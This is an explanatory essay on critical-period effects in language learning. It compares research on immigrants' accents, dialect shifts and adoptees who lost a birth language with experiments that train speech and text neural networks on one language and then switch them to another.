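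This is a good reply, but everyone in the experiment had started by the age of eight, so the experiment cannot show what happens to people who start at twenty. Like the accents of the Italians who reached Canada at six, it also suggests that small deficits begin in early childhood. Abrahamsson and Bylund accept that researchers have found no measurable change in the brain that explains the pattern, and that age of acquisition may be a proxy for social or psychological causes. The tests do show that people can sound native without matching native speakers in detail.

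Another weakness of listeners is that they react to what they believe about a speaker. In *Age, maturational constraints and the critical period for language acquisition*, Abrahamsson describes playing 90 Swedes the same clip of a late learner with a very slight accent. Some had been told that the speaker came to Sweden as a child, and others that the speaker came as an adult. This affected how they evaluated the clip and what they remembered of it, but not their assessment of the speech itself.

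### Teaching adults to hear "r" and "l"

Laboratory training is a better way to study what practice does for most people than looking at talented people who have spent decades in a country, because researchers can measure the same learners before and after a known amount of practice. The classic case is English "r" and "l", which Japanese speakers tend to hear as one consonant.

Early attempts to teach the difference between "r" and "l" used a computer-generated word that changed in small steps from "rock" to "lock". Learners improved on these sounds and on a similar series from "rake" to "lake". But they did not improve at telling natural words apart, according to *High or low*, a comparison of phonetic training in adults and children. They seem to have learned the peculiarities of one artificial voice.

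In 1991 Logan, Lively and Pisoni trained six Japanese learners to tell "r" from "l" using natural speech from five people. The learners heard words from 68 pairs such as "read" and "lead", with the "r" or "l" in various positions. After each word they pressed a button to say which of the pair they had heard, and were told at once whether they were right. Over 15 sessions their accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.9%. They started well above the 50% expected from guessing, and training removed about a third of their errors. The improvement carried over to new words from the same voices, but the learners did less well with a new voice. In a follow-up study, people kept all their gains for three months. After six months their accuracy had fallen somewhat but was still higher than before training.

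Many researchers have since used this method, known as high variability phonetic training, for vowels, consonants and the tones of Chinese. A recent meta-analysis pooled 79 studies and expressed the average gain in standard deviations:

effect size ≈ difference between the average scores ÷ standard deviation of the scores

In a meta-analysis, people scored 0.92 standard deviations higher after training than before. Some of that gain comes from taking the same test twice, so the comparison with untrained people is more informative. That difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which would put the average trained learner ahead of about three quarters of untrained ones. There was also evidence that the gains last long-term, and more limited evidence that they transfer to new words and voices.

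It is less clear that learners need to hear many voices. A 2022 replication found no advantage for several voices over one, and the researchers suspect that variety in the words matters more.

Listening practice improves speaking less than it improves listening. In a 1997 study, Japanese learners who had practised only listening became about 16% better at hearing "r" and "l" and about 6% better at saying them. Those who improved most at hearing the sounds did not reliably improve most at saying them. A second meta-analysis, of 31 studies, found that pronunciation improved by an average of 10.5% for words used in the training and 4.5% for other words, but found no strong evidence that these gains last. In *Impact of Perceptual Training on Comprehensibility in Spontaneous Speech*, Moutis (2025) sees strong evidence that such training makes learners' words and sentences more intelligible, but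 considers it only possible that it reduces the effort listeners need to understand them.

Adults can therefore change how they sort sounds, which the strictest version of the critical period hypothesis would rule out. The changes are modest, but 15 training sessions are unlikely to undo decades of hearing one consonant. Researchers also usually test only the few sounds covered in training, not the whole accent.

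### Moving to another dialect

Someone who moves from Toronto to Oxford and starts to sound English is changing how they pronounce a language they have spoken since infancy. This is more like retraining a model than learning a new language is.

In a study published in 1992, Chambers followed six Canadian children and teenagers from two families who had moved to southern England. They took up new words, such as "trousers" for "pants", sooner than new pronunciations. They picked up simple changes of pronunciation faster than complicated ones, and the youngest child, aged nine, had changed pronunciation much more than the oldest teenagers. Chambers concluded that people who move by the age of seven will almost certainly acquire a new dialect perfectly, that people who move at 14 or later almost certainly will not, and that those in between vary. Six people are too few to establish exact ages,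 but the pattern contradicts Scovel's suggestion that an adult can learn a new dialect without an accent.

Chambers also found that the young Canadians dropped old rules faster than they acquired new ones. Canadians typically pronounce the "t" in "putting" almost like a "d", and a speaker can simply stop doing that. Adopting the long southern English vowel in "bath" is harder, because the speaker has to learn which words have it ("bath" and "dance" do, "gas" does not). However, a teenager who drops a habit among English classmates may not have lost it, and may still fall back into it on the phone to Canada.

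Adults who move to a new region also change their accent, but they tend to acquire the local one only partially. Munro, Derwing and Flege studied Canadians who had moved to Alabama as adults. Listeners placed their speech between that of Canadians who had stayed at home and that of native Alabamians.

Some adults' accents change even when they haven't moved to a new place. In a 2000 paper, Harrington, Palethorpe and Watson measured the vowels in Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts from the 1950s to the 1980s and compared them with those of women who spoke standard southern British English on the radio in the 1980s. In the 1950s the Queen's "had" sounded rather like "head", as was usual in the upper class at the time. By the 1980s several of her vowels had moved closer to those of the broadcasters but had not reached them. The broadcasters were mostly younger than the Queen and of lower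 social rank.

The Queen was 26 when she gave her first Christmas broadcast, and she had little social reason to imitate other people's English. Her vowels probably drifted because the speech around her was changing. A single speaker is limited evidence, and ageing alters the resonances of the voice somewhat, though it would not obviously push several vowels towards one group's accent.

### When a second language changes the first

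Learning a second language can also shift a native accent. Van Heuven explains this using Flege's theory. English "s" is slightly sharper than Dutch "s", but Dutch learners consistently fail to notice the difference. They treat both sounds as one category, which gradually widens to include the English examples. They end up pronouncing a compromise between the two sounds, which is slightly wrong in English and, eventually, in Dutch too.

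Such shifts can reverse. In 1997 Sancier and Fowler described a Brazilian woman who divided her time between Brazil and the United States. English speakers release a longer puff of air after "p" and "t" than Portuguese speakers do. Her puffs in both languages were longer after some months in America and shorter after some months in Brazil. The differences were only a few thousandths of a second, yet Brazilian listeners could hear an accent in her Portuguese after a stay in America.

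Some Italians in Ottawa fit this pattern. Their consonant timing shifted by about 18 thousandths of a second in ten years, in step with their use of English. Some of the biggest changes in a group of 150 will be only measurement errors, but such errors would not be expected to match people's reports of how much English they used. So a long-settled accent can still shift, and shift back, when someone's habits change.

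Adults can therefore change their accent, but the change usually falls short of the target and may fade if they stop using the new pronunciation. Whether the change seems complete also depends on how it is assessed. The judgments of ten Swedish listeners differed from acoustic measurements of the same people. A developer who judges a retrained model only by its ordinary answers has no more evidence than those listeners had.

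## Adopted children who lost their first language, and speech models that imitate them

When a French family adopts a four-year-old from Korea, the child stops hearing Korean almost immediately. Unlike the Italians in Ottawa, adopted children usually have nobody to speak their first language with. Most forget it within months, even if they are as old as nine when they move, according to The Conversation's *When adopted children forget their birth language, it may not be lost*. They typically catch up with their classmates in the new language within a few years.

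### Korean adoptees in France

In *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults* (2003), Christophe Pallier and colleagues looked for traces of Korean in adults who were born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of about three and nine. All were fluent in French and had no conscious memory of Korean. When tested, they recognised Korean no better than French people who had never heard it. Both groups then listened to sentences in Korean, French and other languages in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The adoptees' brain responses to Korean looked like those of the other French speakers.

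Pallier's team took this as support for an alternative to the critical period. As Pallier (2017) explains it, the connections that handle language gradually stabilise as a child learns a first language, so a second language learned later can change them less. The connections do not permanently lose their plasticity, but continued use of the first language keeps them in place. If a child stops using that language altogether, the network could in effect be reset, and the child could learn the new language as a native speaker does.

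However, a test that finds no trace of the first language may be measuring the wrong thing. Recognising a Korean sentence mostly takes knowledge of words and grammar. Somebody could have lost both and still have kept some of the sound system, which children begin to learn earlier.

### Brains that still respond to Chinese tones

In Mandarin Chinese, pitch distinguishes words. The syllable "ma" means "mother" when the pitch is high and flat, and "hemp" when it rises. French doesn't use pitch this way, so a French listener can hear the difference but doesn't need it to understand words.

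Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, scanned the brains of girls in Montreal while they compared tones in nonsense syllables and hums, which did not require them to know any words. According to *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, a 2015 follow-up with the same participants, the group included 21 girls whom French-speaking families had adopted from China at about one year old, 12 girls who spoke both Chinese and French, and 10 who spoke only French. The adoptees had heard no Chinese for more than twelve years on average, but their brain activity matched that of the girls who still spoke Chinese and differed from that of the girls who knew only French. The follow-up found that the lost Chinese also affected how the adoptees' brains handled French speech sounds.

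*Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* (Norrman, Bylund and Thierry, 2021) found something similar in adults in Stockholm, using electrodes on the scalp. When an odd sound interrupts a series of identical ones, the brain produces a small electrical response within about a third of a second, even if the person is not paying attention. The researchers measured this response while people watched a silent comedy and heard odd sounds that differed from the rest in either a Chinese tone or a Swedish vowel. Swedish speakers responded about equally to both, while Chinese speakers responded more to the tone. Nineteen young adults who had been adopted from China into Swedish families, at an average age of 18 months, also responded more to the tone. The difference was larger than in the Swedish speakers and smaller than in the Chinese speakers.

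Some of these adoptees had visited China briefly or had a few Chinese lessons at school, but none could speak the language. Norrman and colleagues also looked for signs that the old sounds competed with the new ones. Adoptees with a larger response to the tone tended to have a larger response to the Swedish vowel too, whereas competition would have made it smaller. But some people produce stronger signals at the scalp than others, and this alone would make the two responses rise together.

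The lost language may affect the brain's wiring. *The hidden architecture of forgotten first languages in the human brain* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Elise Barbeau and colleagues of two bundles of nerve fibres that connect language areas. These bundles were larger on the left side of the brain in people who spoke French, or French and English, but more evenly balanced in 36 Chinese adoptees and 26 speakers of Mandarin and French. Ancestry could explain part of this difference, since most people in the groups without Mandarin were white. Barbeau's team considers that unlikely because white people who learn a tonal language later in life develop the same pattern. If so, the wiring reflects experience with tones at any age, and the adoptees show that the pattern can remain after that experience ends.

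### Learning Korean a second time

Brain responses do not tell us whether a trace is of any use. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found a way to test this, by measuring savings. With practice counted in sessions, or in training steps for a network,

savings = 1 − (practice needed to relearn ÷ practice a beginner needs)

*Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention* (Choi, Broersma and Cutler, 2017) compared 29 Dutch adults adopted from Korea with 29 other Dutch adults of similar age and education. None of the adoptees had any conscious knowledge of Korean. The researchers taught both groups to tell apart three kinds of Korean consonant that Dutch does not distinguish, one made with a tense throat, one with a relaxed throat and one with a strong puff of air. The two groups did equally well before the training, but after less than two weeks of practice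 the adoptees were better at both identifying and pronouncing the consonants. *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, which covers the pronunciation half of the experiment, reports that Korean listeners identified the adoptees' consonants more accurately than the other group's.

*Enhanced processing of a lost language* (2015), by the same researchers, found that the adoptees had no advantage when they only had to say whether two Korean consonants were the same or different. So a researcher who had used only that test, or had skipped the training, would have concluded that nothing of their Korean was left.

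Another possible explanation was that people who change languages early become better at learning speech sounds in general. *Phonetic learning is not enhanced by sequential exposure* (2018) tested this by teaching the same 58 people some Japanese, which none of them had studied. Japanese distinguishes words by the length of a vowel or a consonant. After 13 training blocks of about eight minutes each, spread over 10 to 12 days, the adoptees did not do significantly better than the others on any test. This makes a general talent an unlikely explanation, and it also counts against an inherited one. A small general advantage is still possible, because the adoptees averaged about 69% correct and the others about 65%, and 29 people per group are too few to tell whether that gap is real.

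Studies in language classes give mixed results. *Early childhood language memory in the speech perception of international adoptees* compared 12 American adoptees from Korea with 13 other students in the second week of their first Korean course, and the adoptees were better at identifying Korean sounds. Another study tested students after about two years of Korean and found no difference. The results may differ because the studies tested different people. Savings in relearning would also produce this pattern, since a head start matters less once the other students have had time to catch up.

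### Age at adoption

Children lose a language much more completely than adults do. A nine-year-old can forget a language they have spoken fluently for years, while people who emigrate as adults generally keep theirs even if they rarely use it. In a 2009 review, Emanuel Bylund concluded that the risk of losing a first language declines slightly during childhood and then drops at around age 12. Abrahamsson puts one of the typical breakpoints in how well people learn a second language at 12 or 13. On the maturational account, both changes could have the same cause, because a brain that has lost plasticity would be worse at acquiring a new language and better at preserving the old one. But practice could also explain the drop in risk, since a twelve-year-old has used the language for much longer than a six-year-old and can also read it.

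It is less clear whether more years with a language leave a stronger trace. In the Dutch experiment, 14 adoptees had left Korea at three to five months old, and the other 15 between 17 months and almost six years. Both groups relearned the consonants equally well, although the younger group had left before they began to talk. Norrman and colleagues found almost no correlation between age at adoption and the response to tones (−0.05). By contrast, Abrahamsson and Bylund cite the Montreal scans as a case where children who had left China later showed stronger traces.

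Age complicates the Dutch comparison. Adoptees who had left Korea as small babies were on average 28 years old when tested, while those who had left later were 35. Choi and colleagues found that younger adoptees scored higher, with a correlation of −0.50 between age and accuracy on the final test. The disadvantage of being older could therefore hide a benefit from hearing Korean for longer. The result still shows that a few months of listening can leave a useful trace.

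### Does losing the first language make room for the second?

If Pallier is right, adoptees should learn their new language better than immigrant children who keep speaking their old one. The 80 Swedish speakers described earlier had lived in Sweden for 28.5 years on average. Those who started Swedish between ages 3 and 8 included both adoptees who had lost their Spanish and immigrants who still spoke it, so the two groups can be compared.

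Losing Spanish did not help the adoptees, who did worst of all four groups on several tests. Abrahamsson and Bylund report that on 12 of 13 measures, late starters did worse than people who had spoken Swedish from birth. Speaking two languages made a clear difference on only two measures, knowledge of proverbs and of idioms, and starting age affected those too. Neither factor affected the remaining measure, the length of the puff of air when people said "p", "t" and "k".

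Abrahamsson and Bylund also point out that Pallier's team never tested the adoptees' French, and described it as native-like based on the experimenter's impression. The Swedish adoptees had no noticeable accent either, and only tests revealed that they fell short of native level.

A defender of the interference account could reply that traces of the adoptees' first language remained and interfered with the new one. Abrahamsson and Bylund find this far-fetched, and they seem right, because an unconscious remnant would have to interfere as much as a language someone speaks every day. They also suggest that the traces themselves may be a sign of lost plasticity, because a brain that stayed fully plastic should have overwritten them.

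The Swedish results are good evidence that interference from continued use of the first language is not the cause, but weaker evidence that the cause is biological. The adoptees had used Spanish for three to eight years before they heard any Swedish, and those years could have shaped how they learned speech sounds even though they later forgot the language. Unlike the immigrant children who came with their parents, they had also lost their families and surroundings, which may have affected their schooling or their language. To separate early experience from maturation, researchers would need a learner that acquires a first language without growing older.

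### Switching a speech recogniser from German to French

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used speech recognisers, which are networks that turn recorded speech into text. These networks keep the same size and depth throughout training, so nothing in them matures.

The researchers collected about 1,000 hours of speech in each of English, French and German. In their models, an encoder processes the sound through 12 layers, each working on the output of the layer below. A decoder then writes out the words one token at a time. The researchers gave the models recordings and transcripts but no list of each language's sounds, so any knowledge of those sounds had to come from the recordings.

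They trained a model on one language and then switched abruptly to another, keeping all the model's weights and replacing only the recordings and the set of tokens. In most experiments, they switched after 8,400 updates. At that point, a model trained on German got 13.8% of words wrong, compared with 6.2% after full training, so it had learned the basics of German but could still improve.

A falling learning rate could preserve early learning by making later updates too small to erase it. Plantinga and colleagues therefore left out the decline, although it would have improved the models a little. Adding a final round of training with a falling rate reduced the German error rate from 6.17% to 5.34%. They kept the usual gradual rise over the first 12,000 updates, so the models learned their first language while the rate was still rising. The researchers describe the models' plasticity as constant,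 which is not strictly true, but the rise should have made the first language easier to overwrite because later updates were larger.

After the switch to French, the models lost German very quickly. To measure this, the researchers connected the encoder, as it trained on French, to the decoder from before the switch and had the combined model transcribe German. After 4,000 updates on French, it predicted only 25.9% of German tokens correctly. It predicted 25.4% correctly from scrambled audio, because a decoder can guess some tokens from the preceding words alone. The old decoder was therefore getting almost no useful information from the encoder, though some information about German might have survived in a form it could not use.

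The German-French model learned French quickly, reaching 80% accuracy after 3,000 updates on French, 30% fewer than a model trained from scratch needed. With the same total number of updates, it predicted 93.6% of French tokens correctly, compared with 93.7% for a French-only model.

### Traces in the lowest layers

Plantinga and colleagues looked for traces of German in two ways. First, they froze the model's weights and trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to identify which of 51 speech sounds was present at each moment. Freezing the weights meant the classifier could only use information already in the model. The classifier worked best on layers 5 to 8, where the models seem to represent individual speech sounds. The German-French model's advantage over the French-only model was largest in layers 1 to 4, smaller in layers 5 to 8, and absent in the top four.

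For the second method, they played 500 German recordings to each model. At every layer, they calculated how similar the model's internal responses were to the two recordings in each of the 124,750 possible pairs. They then checked whether the pairs had the same order of similarity in two models. This method can compare networks whose individual weights have nothing in common.

In the lowest four layers, the German-French model stayed slightly closer to a German-only model than a French-only model was. On a scale where 0% is the similarity between models of different languages and 100% is the similarity between models of the same language, the remaining trace of German was 8.3% (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%). It levelled off after about 15,000 updates on French. The eight layers above showed almost no trace.

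The size of the trace depended on how long the model had trained on its first language. Measured on a slightly different scale, it rose from about 4% after 3,400 updates to about 8% after 5,000, then shrank slightly by 8,400. The researchers call this an optimal window. However, the comparison covers only a short stretch of training, and in one of the four language pairs, English to French, the trace kept growing.

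### A control model that had learned English first

German and English are closely related, and many of the acoustic patterns useful for recognising one are also useful for the other. So the German-French model might not have kept anything specifically German. To test this, the researchers trained a control model on English and then French, which put it through the same kind of switch without any exposure to German.

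The control model also showed a trace of German (6.3%). Its confidence interval overlaps heavily with the German-French model's, so the similarity measure cannot distinguish a memory of German from general knowledge that English would also have provided. The classifier separated the two somewhat better. Across six language combinations, it identified the sounds of the lost language more accurately in models that had learned it than in the controls.

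Relearning gave the clearest answer. The researchers trained all the models on German and counted the updates they needed to reach 70% accuracy. The German-French model needed 14.3% fewer than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than the control. If the French-only model had needed 1,000 updates, the German-French model would have needed 857 and the control about

857 ÷ (1 − 0.128) ≈ 983

Earlier training on English therefore saved less than 2%, and nearly all of the savings came from earlier training on German. This is surprising because, by the similarity scores, English left a trace three quarters as large as German did. A model's similarity to a German-only model is evidently a poor guide to how fast it will relearn German.

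The Japanese experiment served the same purpose for the Dutch adoptees. In both cases, the learners had an advantage only in the language they had lost.

Plantinga and colleagues swapped layers between the German-French and French-only models to find out which part of the network was responsible. They then gave the combined networks 2,000 updates on French, changing only the connecting parts of the inserted layers so that the pieces fitted together, before training them on German again. Swapping layers 1 to 4 shrank the German-French model's advantage more than swapping the middle or upper layers did. The abstract says the advantage disappeared, but the introduction says only that the swap removed a significant fraction of it. Both results are better evidence than the similarity scores, because they show that the low layers affect relearning, while the scores show only that the layers differ.

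### Is the early learning entrenched?

Plantinga and colleagues explain the result by the order in which a network builds its knowledge. The low layers detect simple patterns in the sound, and the higher layers depend on them. Changing a low layer could therefore disrupt all the layers above it, while changing a high layer affects little else. The researchers conclude that early low-level learning becomes entrenched because later learning depends on it. This would also explain why Korean adoptees in Sweden had an advantage with Korean sounds but scored below Swedes without a Korean background in judging Korean grammar.

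The experiment shows that low-level learning survives, but not that it resists change. French and German share much of their acoustics, so the low layers may have kept their German patterns because those patterns also worked for French. Training would then have changed them little, even if nothing else in the model depended on them. The final accuracy of 93.6% fits this explanation at least as well, because keeping the German patterns barely reduced the German-French model's accuracy. A harder test would use a second language that needs different low-level patterns, and check whether the early patterns limit how well the model learns it.

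Adoptees who reached Sweden between the ages of 3 and 8 fell short of native speakers on most tests decades later, but the switched models did not fall measurably short in their second language. Like adoptees, the models keep a trace of the lost language, but they do not show the lasting deficit that usually leads people to propose a critical period. The measure may have been too coarse to detect one, since the share of correctly predicted tokens is an overall score. The adoptees also seemed native until researchers tested them in detail.

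The result weakens one argument for the maturational account. Abrahamsson and Bylund suggested that traces of a lost language might point to lost plasticity, but here similar traces appeared in networks that could change at least as much after the switch as before it. Plantinga and colleagues argue that experience should therefore be the default explanation, and that anyone who proposes a biological one must show what maturation adds. This is a reasonable way to explain the traces. They also say that their models cannot show how maturation might interact with learning in a child, and that biology may still play a part.

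The experiments also have more practical limits. The researchers trained at least three models for each condition, with different random starting weights and data order, and five to seven for some measurements. With so few models, the confidence intervals may be too narrow. They used only three languages, all fairly closely related and none tonal, whereas the Montreal adoptees had moved from Chinese to French. They also tried only one size of network and did not test grammar.

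The timing of the switch limits the comparison most. Even the latest switch came while the first language was still well short of its final level, so these models resemble an adopted child more than someone who emigrates at thirty. Their results don't show whether a fully trained German model would learn French equally well. Researchers have tried such late switches with text-trained models and found no critical period.

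## Language models given a second language late

A language model trained thoroughly on German and then switched to English learns English well but loses almost all of its German. Adults who emigrate from Germany, by contrast, usually keep their German and never quite master English. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested this difference in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*. The study came out in 2025 in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

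The researchers wanted to test some psychologists' claim that a critical period needs no biological clock, because any system that learns successfully becomes harder to change as a result. Some early work with very small networks supported this claim. But if it covers every successful learner, one network that learns a first language well and stays flexible would refute it.

### Five training schedules

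Constantinescu and colleagues trained two standard kinds of model from scratch. GPT-2, with 137 million weights, predicts the next token. RoBERTa, with 125 million, fills in tokens hidden throughout a text. In the main experiment, the first language was German or Finnish and the second was English. Each language had 600 million tokens of subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles, and the models went through this text six times.

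A model's "age" at first exposure to English was the amount of first-language training it had already had. Each experiment compared only two ages, zero and the end of first-language training, so the results can't show whether the effect of age changes somewhere in between. But every bilingual model got the same amount of English, which researchers can't arrange for immigrants.

| Schedule | Training | English as L2 | L1 at the end |
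|---|---|---|---|
| One language | English, then other English texts | Best | Still improving |
| Interleaved | Both languages alternate from the start | Slightly worse than sequential | Kept |
| Sequential | L1, then L2 | Worse than one language | Almost all lost |
| Sequential, then interleaved | L1, then both | Worse than sequential in GPT-2, better in RoBERTa | Kept |
| Sequential with penalty | L1, then L2 with a penalty for changing important weights | Much worse | Partly kept |

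The last column comes from a second experiment that made English the L1, so that the researchers could follow its loss with English tests.

They scored grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in which one sentence is ungrammatical, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The test resembles the sentence judgments that Johnson and Newport asked of immigrants. They also measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. These models reached a perplexity of about 2.4 per character in English, which means they were as uncertain as if they were choosing among 2.4 equally likely characters. Neither measure captures anything like an accent, since the models never process sound.

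### Good at the second language, bad at keeping the first

Models that began English late ended up with slightly better English than those that had it from the start, the opposite of what should happen if models were like people. The difference was clearer in RoBERTa than in GPT-2. When the researchers extended training to 48 passes through each language, the two schedules gave about equal results.

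The L1 results are even less like the human ones. After the switch, models quickly lost their first language and by the end had forgotten nearly all of it, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Eight times as much L1 training did not prevent this, which is good evidence that practice alone does not entrench a language in a network of this kind. Models that kept training on their L1 alongside the L2, a method called replay, forgot none of their L1.

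The comparison between early and late starters is a little unfair. By the end, the sequential models had to predict only English, while the interleaved models still had to predict both languages with the same number of weights. This makes a sequential model more like a child adopted abroad than an immigrant. The models that kept using their L1 are a closer match for immigrants, but their results differed between the two designs. If it kept using its L1, GPT-2 learned English less well, while RoBERTa learned it better. The GPT-2 result is at least reminiscent of the Italians in Ottawa whose accents were stronger when they spoke more Italian.

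Which language came first also mattered surprisingly little. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, the researchers tried ten human languages and the programming language Java as the L1. English perplexity was generally a bit worse after less closely related languages, but grammar scores varied almost at random, and Java improved them more than most of the human languages did. The average grammar score could hide differences between rules, since immigrants find some rules much harder than others. Muller, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing for experience-driven critical period effects in a large language model*, therefore looked at individual rules from earlier studies of people. Learning patterns differed from rule to rule but mostly did not resemble a human critical period.

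### Building a critical period into a model

Constantinescu and colleagues then tried to produce the human pattern by making the models less plastic once they had learned their first language. They used a method called elastic weight consolidation. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) had introduced it for the opposite purpose, to let a network keep learning without forgetting what it had already learned.

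The method ties each weight to its old value as if with a spring. The springs differ in stiffness, because some weights matter much more than others to what the network already knows. To estimate a weight's importance, *F*, the program samples tokens from the trained model's own predictions in the L1. It works out how sharply the log probability of each one would change with that weight, squares the result and averages over many tokens. Training on the L2 then minimises

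total loss = L2 loss + λ × Σ *F*ᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

where θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, θᵢ\* is its value at the end of L1 training, and λ sets the overall strength. (Kirkpatrick and colleagues write λ/2 in place of λ.)

Suppose λ is 20, one weight has an importance of 0.5, and another has an importance of 0.001. Moving the first by 0.1 adds 20 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.0002. If either change would lower the English loss by 0.05, only the second would reduce the total loss. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so moving the first weight by 0.2 would add 0.4.

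Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on a network that learned a series of tasks, each of which involved recognising handwritten digits with their pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. Ordinary training wiped out the earlier tasks. Restricting changes to every weight equally protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second properly. When the restriction on each weight matched its importance, the network could do both. The method also let one network learn several Atari games in turn, whereas with ordinary training it never learned more than one. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a study also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the digit experiments and again found much less forgetting, though the method slightly hindered learning new tasks.

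With languages, the trade-off was much worse. Strong penalties preserved the L1 but almost completely blocked the L2, while under weak ones the model learned the L2 but forgot the L1. Constantinescu and colleagues could keep the L1 at the level of a one-language model only with an L2 loss about 1.5 higher. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the model typically gave the correct token about *e*^1.5, or 4.5, times less probability. Under a given penalty, the L2 stopped improving at a certain level, however long the model trained. The formula suggests that this happens because, at some distance from the old weights, any further improvement in English increases the penalty by more than it reduces the loss.

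One change produced both halves of the human pattern, poor L2 learning and a well-preserved L1. The researchers partly shaped this result by choosing λ (20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa) so that the two languages would end up at about the same level. They present the penalty as a stand-in for a biological loss of plasticity, but only its timing resembles a biological schedule. Which weights it protects depends entirely on what the model has already learned, so it imitates entrenchment at least as much as maturation. Lowering the learning rate for every weight would imitate maturation more closely.

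The value of λ also can't be used on its own to compare plasticity across experiments. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* applied the same penalty, again with λ at 20, to its tiny two-layer model. The penalty shrank changes to the weights that mattered for English by only about 6%, and the two layers responded to English sentences almost as they did in a model without the penalty. One likely reason is that the estimates of *F* depend on details such as how much text the program uses to compute them.

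Another way to build in a critical period is to limit a model's working memory early in training and then gradually relax the limit, as Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025) do in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*.

### Speech models trained on parents talking to children

Accents are about sound, so a speech model is a fairer test than a text model. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) used recordings of parents talking to small children at home, with 129 hours of English, 107 of Japanese and 82 of French. For each language pair, they cut the larger set to the size of the smaller one.

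Their model, HuBERT, learns from audio without transcripts. A program first groups similar short moments of sound. The model then learns to predict which group each moment belongs to in stretches of the recording that are hidden from it. In later rounds, the program groups the moments by the internal responses of an earlier version of the model.

The researchers trained models on an L1 for up to 120,000 steps and saved copies at ten points, the earliest after 5,000 steps. They then trained each copy for another 120,000 steps, either on the L2 alone or on both languages. They ran everything twice with different random seeds.

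To test a model, they played it three short clips, such as "dig", "dog" and another "dig" by a different speaker. They took the responses of the model's ninth layer, which represents speech sounds well, and computed

score = distance from the third clip to the wrong match − distance to the right match

A positive score counts as correct. If the second "dig" is 0.40 away from "dog" and 0.30 away from the first "dig", the score is 0.10 and the model has told the vowels apart. The test had 2,214 such triplets, all in English.

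English accuracy generally rose or stayed level as the start of English training was delayed, whether the first language (L1) was Japanese or French and whether or not L1 training continued. A critical period would have made accuracy fall with the delay. When English was the L1 and training on it stopped, the models that had trained on it longest lost the most accuracy. Those that had switched early got better at English while training on the other language.

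Both results have other possible explanations. The late starters had equal L2 training but more training overall, up to 240,000 steps against 125,000 for the earliest starters, and Koga and colleagues think that practice in any language improves the ability to tell sounds apart. The early starters may also have had worse sound groups for their L2 training, because these came from each model's own L1 copy, and a copy saved after 5,000 steps probably sorts sounds rather crudely. This would help explain the odd finding that no bilingual model matched one trained only on English, and that a short period of L1 training did more harm than a long one. The researchers acknowledge that their training method may have caused part of the gap.

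The forgetting result is the difference between accuracy before and after the switch. After 5,000 steps of English, a model's accuracy can't fall far but can rise a lot with any further training, so a larger drop in the models that switched late does not necessarily mean they ended up worse at English.

The same three researchers got somewhat different results in an earlier experiment, reported in *音声モデルにおける Critical Period仮説の検証* ("Testing the critical period hypothesis in speech models", 2025). Their models learned English first, with French added after 50,000 to 400,000 steps. French accuracy peaked in models that started French at about 250,000 steps, which does not fit a critical period. But models that started at 100,000 or 150,000 steps improved at French during the bilingual stage, while those that started at 300,000 or later got slightly worse. The two earliest starters also separated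 French sounds by a wider margin than the later ones. The researchers took this as a sign of greater plasticity in early learners.

However, models that had never been trained on French already scored well on the French test, so the test may have been too easy to show much. The experiment also used the model's second layer instead of the ninth. How flexible these speech models look evidently depends partly on what one measures.

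Koga and colleagues conclude from their later study that innate mechanisms are needed to explain the human pattern, which goes further than the evidence. A network without a critical period shows that learning from data does not always produce a critical period, but human learning could still produce one without any biological schedule. Constantinescu and colleagues more cautiously call their own results only weak evidence for an innate cause.

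### Were the models given a fair chance to become set in their ways?

Constantinescu and colleagues lowered the learning rate during L1 training, as developers normally do, and then raised it again for the L2. This is standard practice in fine-tuning, but it lets the model's weights change in larger steps again, as they did early in L1 training, just before the test of how well it learns a late language. They acknowledge that this may be part of why they found no critical period.

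Their models had also not fully mastered English. GPT-2 scored about 75% on the grammar pairs, whereas people agree with the official answers 89% of the time. Perhaps only a learner that has fully mastered its L1 becomes entrenched in it. The models' small size is a less convincing objection. The networks in which psychologists had earlier found entrenchment were far smaller, and Constantinescu and colleagues suspect that modern models avoid it because they have spare capacity. If so, larger models should be even less prone to entrenchment.

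In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) avoided the learning-rate problem by keeping the rate constant after a short warm-up. They trained GPT-2 models for 64,000 steps on one of 15 first languages, adding English at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps and continuing the first language alongside it. They counted the grammar pairs that a model trained only on English got right but the bilingual model got wrong.

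When both languages began together, a language's grammatical distance from English did not reliably predict this interference (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.37, which could be chance). When English began at step 48,000, distance did predict it (0.74), and more distant languages interfered more. This pattern looks much more like that of a human L2 learner. But the models that started English late also had far less of it, so age and exposure are confounded here, as they are in Ottawa.

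The researchers also trained models on the same unequal amounts of the two languages, but mixed from the beginning. They tested how much a model's judgment of an English sentence changed when a translation into its L1 came just before. The L1 sentence caused fewer new mistakes in the mixed models than in those that had learned the L1 first. So even with the amounts held equal, the order of training affected how easily a model's L1 interferes with its English. This is not quite the same as how well the model knows English, but an overall grammar score can miss such an effect.

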